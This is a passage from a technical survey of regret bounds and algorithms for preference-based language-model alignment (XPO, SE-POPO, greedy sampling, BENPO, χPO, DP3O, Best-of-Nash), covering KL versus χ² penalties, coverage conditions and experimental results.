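Each stage produces a policy that does nearly as well against the sampler as the best policy would. If the sampler is poor, the best policy beats it almost every time, so the new policy must also win often. On a single prompt, a 90% win rate means a reward 2.2 higher than the sampler's. The sampler thus improves by at least a constant amount per stage until it is close to the best, and after that the comparisons fall on the steep part of the sigmoid. Chen and colleagues prove that if a response's reward exceeds the opponent's by no more than 1, its shortfall in reward is at most 20 R_max times its shortfall in win probability.

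The resulting number of labels is of order d R_max^7 log|ℛ| / ε², up to logarithmic factors, where ε is the permitted shortfall and ℛ is the class of candidate rewards. Ignoring constants, at R_max = 5 the factor R_max^7 is about 78,000, compared with about 485 million for e^(4R_max).

XPO's theorem covers the KL-regularised reward at any β the developer chooses, while SE-POPO's covers the reward without the penalty. SE-POPO's theorem requires β to shrink faster than 1/√T and assumes that the KL divergence between the best policy and the reference policy stays bounded. Its main form also assumes that win probabilities are linear in d known features, though Chen and colleagues extend it to more general classes. SE-POPO's result shows that exponential dependence on the reward range is avoidable, but it does not improve on XPO in every setting.

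The two losses are more similar in practice than in theory. The full SE-POPO bonus requires new responses from the policy during every gradient computation, which Chen and colleagues found too slow. They dropped the part that needs those responses and kept the average of σ(−β log(π(y′ | x)/π_ref(y′ | x))) over the sampler's responses y′, which the learner maximises. Like the XPO term, this lowers the likelihood of responses from the comparison policy. They prove that the simplification does little harm when β is small.

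Their experiments also test XPO independently. After three rounds of training from a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, iterative DPO scored 36.1% on AlpacaEval 2, XPO 38.2% and SE-POPO 40.1%. On held-out prompts from the training distribution, judged by the model that had supplied the labels, the win rates were 72.4%, 73.0% and 73.3%. XPO's lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 is again about two points, which makes it somewhat more credible, but XPO scored slightly lower than DPO on MT-Bench. Models trained with either exploratory method also wrote longer answers, averaging about 2,350 characters or tokens compared with 2,260 for DPO. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the bonus, since a policy can reduce the likelihood of existing responses by favouring longer ones.

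In an ablation with plain iterative DPO, the distribution of rewards kept improving between the second and third rounds when both responses in each pair came from the current policy, but hardly changed when one came from the reference policy. A policy that already beats the reference policy nearly 90% of the time learns little from beating it again, because the sigmoid is flat in that range. Under XPO's theory, however, drawing both responses from the current policy is risky. SE-POPO's staged sampler is a compromise, because it stays fixed long enough to expose an optimistic mistake and changes before it becomes too easy to beat.

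### General function approximation and RTPQ

Preference-based reinforcement learning, which includes text generation as a special case, is learning from comparisons between whole sequences of actions. In *Rethinking the Hardness of PbRL* (ICML 2026), Mao, Fan and colleagues prove a √T regret bound for a broad range of model classes. Their algorithm, Recursive Trajectory-based Preference Q-Learning (RTPQ), learns a Q-function from comparisons of complete trajectories. The bound depends on a new version of the eluder dimension, which accounts for feedback that arrives only at the end of a trajectory and only as comparisons. In a linear problem with d features and H steps, the regret is of order dH√T max(H^(3/2), 1/κ), up to logarithms, where κ is a constant of the problem. If κ is the smallest slope of the function that turns rewards into win probabilities, as is usual in this literature, then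 1/κ is again exponential in the reward range.

In *Human-in-the-loop*, Chen and colleagues had already proved a √T bound for general classes, using an algorithm based on optimistic planning. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids such planning by exploring at random, and proves its guarantees under the assumption of a reinforcement-learning oracle. Mao and colleagues call RTPQ simple and provably efficient, but a regret bound limits the number of comparisons, not the work of fitting a Q-function to them. With a language model, that fitting would be another large training problem in every round, whereas XPO does it as part of training the policy.

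### What breaks without a reward

XPO's proof depends on a scalar reward from its first step. It needs r(y) − β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) to be the same for every response, so that the learner can measure optimism on reference responses alone. In the preference game, the formula for the Nash policy replaces r(y) with the win rate against the Nash policy, and this "reward" changes whenever the opponent does. This "reward" also cannot predict labels. In the a, b, c game with a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, the Nash policy's implied reward is 0.13 higher for c than for b. Under the DPO loss, this gap implies a 53% chance that c beats b, but b always wins. The correct policy therefore fits the labels badly even though it is in the class, so the comparison between π_t and π* that replaces the confidence set no longer works.

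The other obstacle is that a game has no single objective to maximise. XPO favours explanations of the data under which the best policy could achieve a high value, but in a symmetric preference game the value at equilibrium is exactly 1/2 whatever the preferences are, so optimism about the value cannot distinguish between candidate preference functions. The candidates differ in how well each opponent does against the current policy, and the strongest opponent may rely on responses that neither the current policy nor the reference policy ever gives. As Nan and colleagues put it, exploration then has to control comparisons against possible opponents as well as discover good responses.

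## Logarithmic regret and what the oracles buy

With a KL penalty, regret in the preference game can grow like log T instead of √T. In ordinary bandit and reinforcement-learning problems without this penalty, no algorithm can guarantee better than √T. The penalty makes a policy's shortfall proportional to the square of the error in the estimated preferences, once that error is small. The algorithms below that reach the log T rate in the preference game need a minimax oracle. Those that don't explore deliberately have guarantees with a factor exponential in 1/β.

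### How the penalty squares the error

Let P̂ be any estimate of the true win probabilities P*, and let π̂ be the exact Nash policy of the game in which P̂ replaces P*. Let Δ(y, y′) = P*(y ≻ y′) − P̂(y ≻ y′) be the estimation error, with the prompt omitted from the notation. Let π̃ be the best opponent of π̂ under P*, and let g be the amount by which π̃'s score against π̂ exceeds 1/2, so that g is half the duality gap. Nan and colleagues bound g in four steps.

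1. Under P̂, no opponent scores more than 1/2 against π̂. The KL terms are the same under P̂ and P*, so g is at most the average of Δ(y, y′) with y drawn from π̃ and y′ from π̂.
2. Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of Δ, so its average is zero when both come from π̂. Subtracting this zero gives g ≤ D e. Here D is the sum of |π̃(y) − π̂(y)| over all responses, and e is the average over y′ from π̂ of the largest |Δ(y, y′)| for any y.
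3. The KL penalty makes J strongly concave in the first policy. Since π̃ maximises J against π̂, and π̂ scores exactly 1/2 against itself, g ≥ (β/2) D².
4. Step 3 gives D ≤ √(2g/β). Substituting this into step 2 gives g ≤ e √(2g/β), and therefore g ≤ 2e²/β.

Doubling g, and using the fact that the square of an average is at most the average of the squares, gives

gap(π̂) ≤ (4/β) E_{y∼π̂}[ max over y′ of Δ(y, y′)² ].

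Step 1 alone gives a first-order bound, gap(π̂) ≤ 2e, which holds with or without a penalty. The squared bound 4e²/β is smaller only when e is below β/2. At β = 0.0025, the value Nan and colleagues used to train a language model with INPO, e must be below 0.00125. For a single pair of closely matched responses, reducing the standard error to that level takes 160,000 comparisons. At β = 0.1, the threshold is 0.05, and reaching it takes 100 comparisons.

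A game with two responses and a uniform reference policy shows both regimes. If response a beats response b with probability p, the Nash policy's log-odds for a are (p − 1/2)/β. The table gives the exact duality gap when the estimate of p is on the wrong side of 1/2.

| β | True p = 49%, estimate 51% | True p = 48%, estimate 52% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0010 | 0.0040 |
| 0.0025 | 0.019 | 0.040 |

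At β = 0.1, the mistaken policy in the first column answers a 52% of the time, so it hardly differs from the right one, and doubling the error quadruples the gap. At β = 0.0025, that policy answers a 98% of the time when it should answer b 98% of the time, and doubling the error only about doubles the gap.

Summing squared errors gives logarithmic regret because the squared error of a well-designed estimate falls roughly like 1/t after t labels, and 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T is about log T. The error itself falls like 1/√t, so summing it instead gives about 2√T.

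Step 1 uses the minimax oracle. If an approximate solver instead returns a policy against which some opponent scores 1/2 + s under P̂, the same algebra gives gap ≤ 4e²/β + 4s. Total regret then stays logarithmic only if s also shrinks like 1/t, so by round 10,000 the solver would have to be accurate to about one part in 10,000. As with Optimistic ELHF, nobody can measure s for a language model.

### Greedy sampling and its exponential factor

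The algorithm in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* has no explorer. In each round it draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, obtains a label, refits the preference model by maximum likelihood, and takes the exact Nash policy of the fitted game as the next policy. With probability at least 1 − δ its regret is of order

e^(1/β) d log(T|𝒫|/δ),

where 𝒫 is a finite class of candidate preference functions that contains the true one and d is the eluder coefficient. This was the first logarithmic bound for general preferences.

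The exponential factor and the lack of a separate exploration step both follow from the form of the policies. Every policy the algorithm can play is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(f(y)/β) for some f between 0 and 1. The exponential and the normalising sum both lie between 1 and e^(1/β), so the ratio of any such policy to the reference policy lies between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β). Every response that the reference policy can produce therefore keeps a positive probability of being sampled. Without the penalty, the best policy could be deterministic and the ratio infinite, which is why greedy methods fail in ordinary bandit problems.

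The proof uses this ratio to extend accuracy on the labelled pairs to the pairs that determine the regret. The labels keep the average squared error small for responses drawn from the reference policy, but the regret depends on the error for responses drawn from the best opponent. The best opponent may produce some responses e^(1/β) times as often as the reference policy does, so the average squared error on its responses can be that many times larger. Each time the proof replaces one policy with another in this way, it can add another factor. In the corresponding theorem for a fixed dataset, the required number of labels includes a factor of e^(8/β), which is about 5 × 10^34 at β = 0.1.

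The paper leaves open whether the factor is necessary. The a, b, c game suggests that this algorithm cannot avoid some exponential dependence. Suppose 𝒫 contains the true preferences and a second model in which every pair ties, and the reference policy is the one from the INPO counterexample. The second model's Nash policy is then the reference policy. In both models b ties with b, so pairs of identical responses cannot distinguish the models. If the learner keeps the second model until a label contradicts it, then at β = 0.02 it waits about 67,000 rounds on average, with a shortfall of about 0.25 in each, and accumulates regret of about 17,000. This wait grows like e^(1/(4β)), far more slowly than the e^(1/β) in the theorem, and the true dependence may lie anywhere between the two.

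The simulations cannot settle this because they set β = 1, where e^(1/β) is only 2.7. With six fixed responses and five-dimensional features, greedy sampling and the optimistic methods learned at nearly the same rate, though greedy sampling had slightly higher cumulative regret. In the general-preference simulation, the optimistic baseline replaced the explorer with Ye and colleagues' practical substitute, which takes the best of a few samples from the current policy. This substitute doesn't search for rare responses either.

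### Bilinear preferences and other penalties

The greedy proof relies on the exponential formula for KL-regularised policies, but Lee and colleagues prove that the squared bound needs only a strongly convex penalty. Nan and colleagues adapted this proof. Lee and colleagues' result means developers could use other penalties, such as the chi-squared divergence, which provably limits over-optimisation, or Tsallis entropy, which can give many responses a probability of exactly zero.

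Lee and colleagues prove this for generalised bilinear preferences. Each response has a known vector of d features φ(y), and

P(y ≻ y′) = μ( φ(y)ᵀ Θ φ(y′) ),

where μ is a known increasing function such as the sigmoid and Θ is an unknown d × d matrix with Θᵀ = −Θ. This skew-symmetry makes every response tie with itself and makes the two win probabilities of a pair add up to one. The rank of Θ is at most 2r.

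Two features are enough to produce a preference cycle. If three responses lie at equal distances around a circle of radius 1 and Θ has entries 0.8 and −0.8 off the diagonal, then with the sigmoid each response beats the next one two thirds of the time, as in the three-group population described earlier. The model also includes ordinary rewards. If one feature is constant and Θ connects only that feature to the others, the expression inside μ becomes a difference of linear rewards.

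For any estimate of Θ, Lee and colleagues bound the gap by a multiple of the expected squared length of (Θ − Θ̂)φ(y), where y comes from the estimated Nash policy. They derive regret bounds for two algorithms, under an assumption that the available responses cover the feature space. Ignoring logarithmic factors other than those shown, greedy sampling has regret of order

min( d⁴ (log T)² / (β C), d² √(T/C) ),

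where C depends on the set of available responses. The second algorithm, explore-then-commit, gathers comparisons in an opening phase, fits a low-rank Θ, and then keeps to the resulting Nash policy. Its regret is of order √(rT/β) / C², with an alternative bound of order T^(2/3) that does not contain β. The conference abstract by Lee and colleagues gives these rates without C.

The algorithm with the worse rate in T can have a much better guarantee in practice. With d = 100, r = 1, β = 0.1, and C and all other constants set to one, the explore-then-commit bound is about 3,200 after a million rounds. Both bounds for greedy sampling exceed a million by then, so they guarantee nothing. The logarithmic bound becomes smaller than the explore-then-commit bound only after about 10^24 rounds.

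The displayed logarithmic rate contains only 1/β, but Nan and colleagues list this result among those with an exponential dependence under the KL penalty. The exponential presumably comes from the coverage assumption. They credit Nayak and colleagues (2025) with a logarithmic bound that avoids the exponential but requires linear function approximation. Lee and colleagues say that payoffs in that setting are linear in known features of the response pair. They consider this less realistic for language models, where features usually describe one response at a time.

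### BENPO chooses the opposing response

Nan and colleagues' Bonus-Explorer ENPO (BENPO) has logarithmic regret without the exponential factor, for any finite class 𝒫 that contains the true preference function. It closely resembles Optimistic ELHF, but searches for a single response instead of a whole explorer policy. Each round has five steps.

1. Fit P̂_t to all past labels by maximum likelihood.
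2. Call the minimax oracle to obtain π_t, the exact Nash policy of the game with P̂_t.
3. Draw a prompt x_t and one response y_t from π_t.
4. For every possible opposing response y′, compute the bonus b_t(y′) defined below, and choose the response ŷ_t with the largest bonus.
5. Ask the labeller to compare y_t with ŷ_t.

The bonus adapts the uncertainty measure of Optimistic ELHF to a single pair of responses:

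b_t(y′) = min( 1, √γ · max over P, P′ in 𝒫 of |P(y_t ≻ y′) − P′(y_t ≻ y′)| / √(λ + S_t(P, P′)) ).

S_t(P, P′) is the sum of the squared differences between P and P′ on the pairs already labelled, λ is between 0 and 1, and γ = 4 log(2T|𝒫|/δ) + λ.

In the INPO counterexample, y_t is almost certainly b in the first round. The comparison of b with itself has no uncertainty, so the learner immediately chooses a or c as the opponent, however rare they are under the reference policy.

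The regret proof follows directly from the squared inequality. With high probability, b_t(y′) is at least the model's error on y_t against y′, for every y′ at once. Since ŷ_t has the largest bonus, b_t(ŷ_t) also bounds the worst-case error in the inequality, and the gap of π_t is at most 4/β times the expected value of b_t(ŷ_t)². The learner never has to convert errors on reference responses into errors on the opponent's responses, so no factor e^(1/β) appears. The squared bonuses add up to at most γ d, where d is again the eluder coefficient. Allowing for random sampling, the gaps add up to at most

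(8/β) γ d + (16/β) log(2/δ).

Nan and colleagues state the result differently in two places. The main text gives order d log(T|𝒫|/δ)/β, while the theorem in the appendix has an additional factor of log T. The explicit sum above supports the main text's version. But d usually grows with T, like log T in linear models, so even the smaller bound is of order (log T)² in those models. The same applies to the greedy bound.

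The remaining factor 1/β still makes the bound large when β is small. Suppose there are a million candidate models, d = 10, δ = 5%, λ = 1 and T is one million. At β = 0.1, the explicit bound limits the average gap to about 0.10. At β = 0.0025 the limit is 4.1, which is uninformative because no gap here can exceed 2. For the same algorithm, the first-order inequality gives a bound of order √T, which limits the average gap to about 0.10 at every β. With d still fixed at 10, the logarithmic bound becomes smaller than this one at β = 0.0025 only after about 2 billion labels. At the values of β that practitioners use, the absence of e^(1/β) therefore matters much more than the improvement from √T to log T.

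BENPO doesn't have to wait for rare responses to appear because it assumes an exact search over all possible responses. For text, step 4 has to search all possible strings for one response and, for each candidate, find the two preference models that disagree most about it. BENPO reduces the number of labels needed, but an implementation that replaces this search with sampling may still have to generate exponentially many responses, by Foster and colleagues' lower bound.

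### The claim that exploration is unnecessary

Taken alone, the greedy result suggests that deliberate exploration is unnecessary. In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, Kang (2026) goes further and proves that, when a reward exists, greedy methods can have bounded total regret however long they run. This result uses a different measure, temperature-zero regret, which is the difference in true reward in each round between the best response and the one that the fitted reward ranks highest. The probabilities that the policy assigns to other responses do not affect this measure.

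The difference matters because KL-regularised regret reaches zero only when the policy gives every response the right probability. Suppose response A's true reward is 0.5 higher than response B's, but the learner estimates the gap as 0.1. The learner ranks A first, so the temperature-zero regret is zero, but the KL-regularised policy still gives A too little probability. Kang argues that the top response is what matters when developers use a reward model to rank or select outputs.

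Kang assumes a compact class of continuous reward functions that contains the true one. Under every reward function in the class, the best response must beat all others by at least a fixed margin. A fitted reward that picks a wrong response then predicts the labels worse than the true reward by at least some minimum amount. The probability of fitting such a reward after n labels falls exponentially in n, and the sum of these probabilities over all rounds is finite. For data drawn from the reference policy, Kang shows that an expected regret of ε requires only on the order of log(1/ε) comparisons.

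The margin is a strong assumption for text, because changing a comma in the best answer produces another answer with almost the same reward. Kang treats the assumption as a restriction to cases where users can notice that the best response is better.

The bounded total can also be enormous. In the two-response example on which online DPO fails, with β = 0.02, suppose the class contains the true reward and a reversed one that puts the good response 0.5 below the ordinary one. Both satisfy the margin. The first pair almost certainly contains the ordinary response twice, so both rewards fit it equally well. If the learner chooses the reversed reward, its next policy produces the good response once in 37 trillion samples, compared with once in 518 before. The learner loses 0.5 in every round until that response appears, so its total loss is about 9 trillion on average. This total does not grow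 with T, so the example is consistent with Kang's theorem.

The greedy theorems and the counterexamples therefore do not conflict. The theorems show that regret grows slowly, or not at all, as T increases with β fixed, while the counterexamples show that the constant in front can grow exponentially as β shrinks. The constant may be small if the reference policy already produces good responses fairly often, because e^(1/β) is only an upper bound on the probability ratios. In that case, greedy sampling is a sensible choice and needs no explorer.

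Kang also describes an extension to general preferences, but a single top response is a poor target when preferences are cyclic, as in the three-group population.

### What each bound requires

The table leaves out logarithmic factors beyond the main rate. An exact fit to the labels is needed in every row.

| Result | Regret | Dependence on β | Class | Further oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic ELHF | √T | None exponential | General preferences, finite class | Minimax, and search for an explorer policy |
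| Greedy sampling | log T | e^(1/β) | General preferences, finite class | Minimax |
| Lee and colleagues, greedy | (log T)² | 1/β shown; exponential under KL according to Nan and colleagues | Bilinear in known features | Minimax |
| Lee and colleagues, explore-then-commit | √T | 1/√β shown | Bilinear, low rank | Minimax |
| Nayak and colleagues | log T | None exponential | Linear | Minimax |
| BENPO | log T | 1/β | General preferences, finite class | Minimax, and search over all responses |
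| Kang, top response only | Constant | Not shown; exponential in the example above | Rewards with a margin | Exact KL-regularised policy for the fitted reward |

Greedy sampling needs a minimax oracle because it handles general preferences, not because its regret is logarithmic. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it needs only the optimal policy for the fitted reward, and this policy has the closed form from which DPO is derived. Kang notes that exact online DPO produces the same sequence of policies as fitting a reward and optimising against it. So when a reward exists, the greedy approach can reach logarithmic regret with one exact optimisation per round, although the exponential factor remains. For the preference game, Nan and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm can reach logarithmic regret with optimisation oracles alone.

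## Learning the preference model separately

An algorithm can avoid the minimax oracle by first fitting an explicit preference model to the labels. It then treats that model as the true preferences and approaches the model's Nash policy through ordinary policy updates, each of which is a standard training run. However, the policy can move to responses on which the fitted model is wrong. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) limits this movement with a stronger penalty than KL and gives a bound on the duality gap for its iterative χPO. The bound covers learning from a fixed dataset, so it is not a regret bound.

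### Why a KL penalty is too weak

Suppose a fitted model has a root-mean-square error of e on pairs drawn from the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average error when one response comes from another policy π is at most e √(1 + 2D), where

D = ½ E_ref[(π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)²]

is the χ² divergence of π from the reference policy. If π always gives one response with reference probability p, then D = (1/p − 1)/2 and the error can grow by a factor of 1/√p. For a one-in-a-million response that factor is 1,000, so a model that is accurate to one percentage point on ordinary pairs may be completely wrong about it. The KL divergence of the same policy is only log(1/p), or 13.8. A KL penalty therefore grows far more slowly than the error it is meant to guard against.

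The two penalties also differ in how far they let the policy move. With rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most e^(1/β) under a KL penalty and about 1 + 1/β under a χ² penalty. At β = 0.05, these limits are about 485 million and 21.

Huang and colleagues use the sum of the two penalties. A χ² penalty alone can set the probability of a response to exactly zero, and the DPO derivation then fails because the policy no longer reveals that response's reward. Any positive amount of KL prevents this. The resulting method for Bradley–Terry preferences, χPO, is DPO with log z replaced by

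φ(z) = z + log z, where z = π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x),

plus a limit on the size of the implied reward differences.

One of their examples shows the effect of the change. The reference policy gives an ordinary response half the time, a bad one almost half the time, and two rare ones 0.05% of the time each. The ordinary response has reward 1/2 and the bad one 0. One rare response has reward 1 and the other 0, but the learner does not know which is which. With probability 14%, a dataset of 1,000 pairs contains neither rare response, and the learner can only guess. If it guesses wrong at β = 0.05, DPO gives the rare response with reward 0 96% of the time. χPO gives it about 0.5% of the time and the ordinary response 99% of the time. Neither method could have identified the best response from these data, but χPO keeps nearly all of the reward that the data support.

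In an experiment on summarising Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model, the two methods did about equally well after one pass over the data at β = 0.05, winning 56.5% and 55.8% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o. After four passes at β = 0.005, χPO still won 51.6% and DPO won 0.5%. Huang and colleagues ran only the Bradley–Terry version, so these results support the penalty but do not test the iterative method for general preferences.

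### Self-play against the fitted model

Iterative χPO takes n labelled pairs, both responses drawn from the reference policy, and never asks for another label.

1. Fit. Choose the preference function P̂ in a class 𝒫 that minimises the average of (1 − P̂(y⁺ ≻ y⁻))² over the labelled pairs. Every function in the class gives the two orders of a pair probabilities that add up to one, so with enough data the minimiser is the true win probability.
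2. Sample. Draw m further pairs from the reference policy, without labels.
3. Update. In each of T rounds, draw an opposing response b from the current policy π_t and use P̂ to predict how often each sampled response beats b. Then train the next policy by least squares on these predictions.
4. Return the uniform mixture of the T policies.

For the third step, write s_π(y) = β φ(π(y)/π_ref(y)). The next policy π is the one for which

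(1 + 1/η) [s_π(y) − s_π(y′)] − (1/η) [s_(π_t)(y) − s_(π_t)(y′)]

comes closest to P̂(y ≻ b) − P̂(y′ ≻ b) over the sampled pairs, up to a rescaling of β. (Huang and colleagues rescale win probabilities to run from −1 to 1.) If φ(z) were just log z, this would be the INPO update with predicted win rates in place of labels. Unlike in INPO, where the sampled pairs also supply the opponents, the opponent here enters through P̂. All the training pairs can therefore come from the reference policy, and the χ² penalty keeps the current policy close enough for those pairs to remain informative.

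Every step is a regression, so the method needs optimisation oracles but no minimax oracle. Ye and colleagues' algorithm for fixed datasets instead builds a confidence set of preference models and solves a max-min problem over it.

The theorem sets the number of regressions to T = mn/(nV² + m), where V ≥ 2 bounds the size of the displayed expression. With V = 2 and four unlabelled pairs for every labelled one, T is n/2. A dataset of 60,000 labels would then require 30,000 rounds of fine-tuning and a mixture of 30,000 models, whereas INPO's experiments used three rounds.

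### What the data must cover

The theorem assumes that 𝒫 contains the true preference function and that the policy class Π contains the exact update from every policy in the class under every candidate preference function. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor, the gap of the returned mixture in the game without a penalty is then at most

s(C) + C [ V log(|Π|/δ)/√m + log(|Π||𝒫|/δ)/√n ]

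for every C ≥ 1. The term s(C) is the coverage condition. It measures how much better the best opponent does against the returned policy than the best opponent whose χ² divergence from the reference policy is at most C on every prompt. The bound is small if some nearly optimal opponent stays close to the reference policy. Other policies in the class may be poorly covered without doing any harm, which is the main gain over earlier conditions.

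Huang and colleagues say in the text that order C/ε² labels are enough for a gap of ε when the data cover every policy, but their displayed bound is proportional to C/√n, which implies order C²/ε² labels. The C² is plausible because, if K responses are equally likely, C is about K/2 and only two in K² sampled pairs compare any given two responses.

In the a, b, c game from the INPO counterexample, with β = 0.02, the policy that always answers a has a χ² divergence of about 134,000 from the reference policy. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound requires almost 2 trillion labels for a gap of 0.1. INPO would sample its first a or c after about 67,000 pairs. The bound is a worst case, but fitting a separate model does not remove the need to sample rare responses.

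With a scalar reward, a much weaker condition is enough. χPO competes with any policy that the reference policy covers well, even if the data leave out other responses. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do the same for general preferences. In their example, the reference policy produces responses 1, 2 and 3, which tie with one another, but never produces response 4. The learner knows that one of two preference functions is true. The table gives the result of response 4 against each of the others.

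| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First possibility | ties | always wins | always loses |
| Second possibility | always wins | ties | always wins |

Response 1 is unbeaten in the first case and response 2 in the second, and the data can contain many examples of both responses. But labels on responses 1, 2 and 3 look the same in both cases. The learner's best hedge is to give response 2 half of the probability and responses 3 and 4 a quarter each, and some opponent still wins 62.5% of the time in each case. Collecting more of these labels doesn't help, because the decisive opponent is missing from the data.

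An online learner would solve this problem with a few comparisons against response 4, which is one reason an offline guarantee is not a regret guarantee. Iterative χPO runs its T rounds on a fixed set of labels, and the theorem bounds only the gap of the final mixture. Regret also counts the policies the learner plays while collecting labels.

A developer could convert one guarantee into the other by labelling reference pairs for the first n rounds and playing the resulting mixture after that. The first phase adds regret of up to order n, and the second adds order C/√n per round. With the best choice of n, total regret over T rounds is of order (CT)^(2/3), which is worse than √T. If the strongest opponents lie outside the data, s(C) never shrinks and regret grows in proportion to T.

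### How much a separate model contributes in practice

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, argue that much of iterative DPO's advantage over offline DPO comes from the explicit preference model that many iterative pipelines fit first and then use to label new responses. Researchers often credit the advantage to the fresh responses themselves.

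In one experiment, neither offline DPO nor its iterative version has extra human information. A reward model trained from Mistral-7B stands in for the true preferences: it relabels a public dataset of dialogues and evaluates the final policies. Offline DPO trains a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model directly on the labeled data from about 4,700 training prompts. The iterative version first fits a preference model from the same starting checkpoint, using the same labels. In each of three rounds, it generates eight responses per prompt for a third of the prompts, then trains on the responses that the fitted model ranks best and worst for each prompt.

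DPO also defines an implicit preference model, because its log-ratios predict which response should win. The explicit model matched the true win probabilities more closely than the implicit one and was better at picking the best and worst of 2 to 16 responses. Zhang, Zhou and Cai attribute the difference to the implicit model's greater flexibility. It adds up log-probabilities over a whole vocabulary at every token, while the explicit model produces a single score from one final linear layer. When they flipped labels at random, the implicit model memorised them, while the explicit model predicted them no better than chance.

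Their own method, DP3O, keeps the explicit model but generates no new responses. It trains the policy on the original pairs with the DPO loss, replacing each label by a soft target

α + (1 − α) P̂(y⁺ ≻ y⁻ | x)

for the preferred response, where α sets the weight of the original label. In the table, each win rate averages the results against the starting model and against the dataset's preferred responses. The middle columns show what happens when a share of the training labels is flipped.

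| Method | Win rate (%) | 30% flipped | 45% flipped | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 0.92 |
| Distilled DPO (fits the explicit model's rewards) | 64.6 | 55.3 | 37.8 | 1.54 |
| DP3O | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO, third round | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 2.67 |

Zhang, Zhou and Cai describe DP3O as comparable to iterative DPO, but with clean labels it closes only half of the gap in win rate between offline and iterative DPO, and about a third of the gap in true reward. So the explicit model explains a good part of the advantage, and fresh responses probably explain the rest. An iterative DPO run labelled by the implicit model would separate the two causes more cleanly, but the main comparison doesn't include one. Because the true preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the experiment tests the effect of fitting a separate model and can't show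 how the methods handle cyclic preferences.

The argument for soft targets is about variance. Suppose the preferred response of a pair truly wins with probability p, and the policy's implicit model predicts q. A single label makes the loss either −log q or −log(1 − q). The soft target p gives the average of these two values every time. A single label therefore adds a variance of

p(1 − p) [log(q/(1 − q))]²

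to the loss on that pair. With p = q = 0.7, the average loss is 0.61 and the added standard deviation is 0.39. Lower variance tightens the bound on how badly the policy's predictions generalise, but the bound also gains a term proportional to (1 − α) times the average error of P̂. More pairs for the policy do not reduce that term. The proof treats P̂ as fixed, although in practice both models learn from the same labels.

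A poor preference model can make iterative DPO lose quality over successive rounds. In the last column, where 45% of the labels were flipped, its win rate fell from 19.3% in the first round to 11.3% in the third. Iterative DPO turns the preference model's predictions into definite labels and uses the responses ranked highest and lowest, where the model's errors are presumably largest. DP3O instead passes on the model's uncertainty, and it loses much less quality.

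DP3O also outscored DPO on larger models, by 2.5 points with Mistral-7B and 1.1 with Llama-3-8B on the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2. In the controlled runs, training with the second model took 68% longer than plain DPO, while the iterative version took almost three times as long as DPO.

### When the labeller is itself a trained model

"No explicit preference model" means that the algorithm doesn't fit one, though the training run may still use one. INPO and XPO fit no preference model because each label goes straight into the policy's loss, but in most of the experiments described so far, a trained reward or preference model supplied those labels. Iterative DPO is a borderline case. In Zhang, Zhou and Cai's experiment, its labeller is a preference model fitted to the offline data, so whether the method has an explicit model depends on whether that first stage counts as part of the algorithm.

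In a regret bound, the labeller's answers define the true preferences. If the labeller is a model, a policy with no regret under the model's preferences may still have regret under people's. Suppose the labeller's win probabilities are within e of people's for every pair. Each of the two terms in the duality gap can then shift by at most e, so a policy with gap g under the labeller has a gap of at most g + 2e under people's preferences. Further rounds reduce g but do not change e.

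An algorithm that fits its own preference model to such labels has two sources of error. The labeller's preferences differ from people's, and the fitted model's predictions differ from the labeller's preferences. More labels reduce only the second error. Fitting a model reduces the number of labels needed, which helps a great deal when the labeller is a person and much less when it is another network of similar size.

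### How an average error becomes a large gap

Developers can measure a preference model's average error on test pairs, but not its largest error over all possible text. In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) work out how much an average error can worsen the results. Their method leaves the policy's weights unchanged and chooses among sampled responses when a prompt arrives.

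The first algorithm, Best-of-Nash, samples N responses from the reference policy, uses a preference model to estimate the win probability for every pair, and computes the Nash policy of this N-by-N game by linear programming. It then returns a response sampled from that policy. The game has no KL penalty. Computing a Nash policy is intractable over all policies but routine here, because the players can choose only among the N sampled responses. The second algorithm, Nash Mirror Descent, replaces the linear program with a sequence of closed-form updates and gives nearly the same guarantee. Both algorithms need N(N − 1)/2 comparisons per prompt, which is 2,016 for N = 64.

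Let ε be the preference model's root-mean-square error on pairs from the reference policy, and let C_uni be the largest coverage coefficient of any policy, which equals 1 divided by the probability of the rarest response. If N is at least 4 C_uni log(2/ε), the gap of Best-of-Nash is at most 3 ε C_uni. Hosseini and colleagues also prove that for any algorithm there are preferences and a preference model with error ε for which the gap is at least

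ε C_uni / (2√2).

The lower bound comes from an error concentrated on one pair. In an example with ten equally likely responses, a preference model has an error of two percentage points. It predicts that response 1 beats each of the others 57% of the time and that the others tie with each other. If the whole error falls on the comparison of responses 1 and 2, the true win rate of response 1 could be 71% or 43%. The learner should always give response 1 if the rate is 71% and response 2 if it is 43%. Since the model's output is the same in both cases, the best the learner can do is split evenly between the two responses, which leaves a gap of at least 0.07 in one of the cases. Drawing more samples does not help. Hosseini and colleagues note that with a scalar reward, the optimal loss grows only with the square root of the coverage of a single good policy.

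For free text the upper bound is weak, because C_uni is astronomically large. At ε = 0.1, a run with N = 64 meets the theorem's condition only if every possible response has a probability of at least 19%. In experiments, however, Best-of-Nash with 64 samples from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model raised the win rate against reference answers from 62.9% to 73.5% on Reddit summaries and from 23.9% to 48.8% on UltraFeedback, as judged by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On the summaries, Best-of-Nash matched a version of the model fine-tuned with DPO. Each test used only 100 prompts, so the standard error of a win rate can be as high as five percentage points. As the paper acknowledges, neither algorithm can recover a good response that the reference policy almost never produces.

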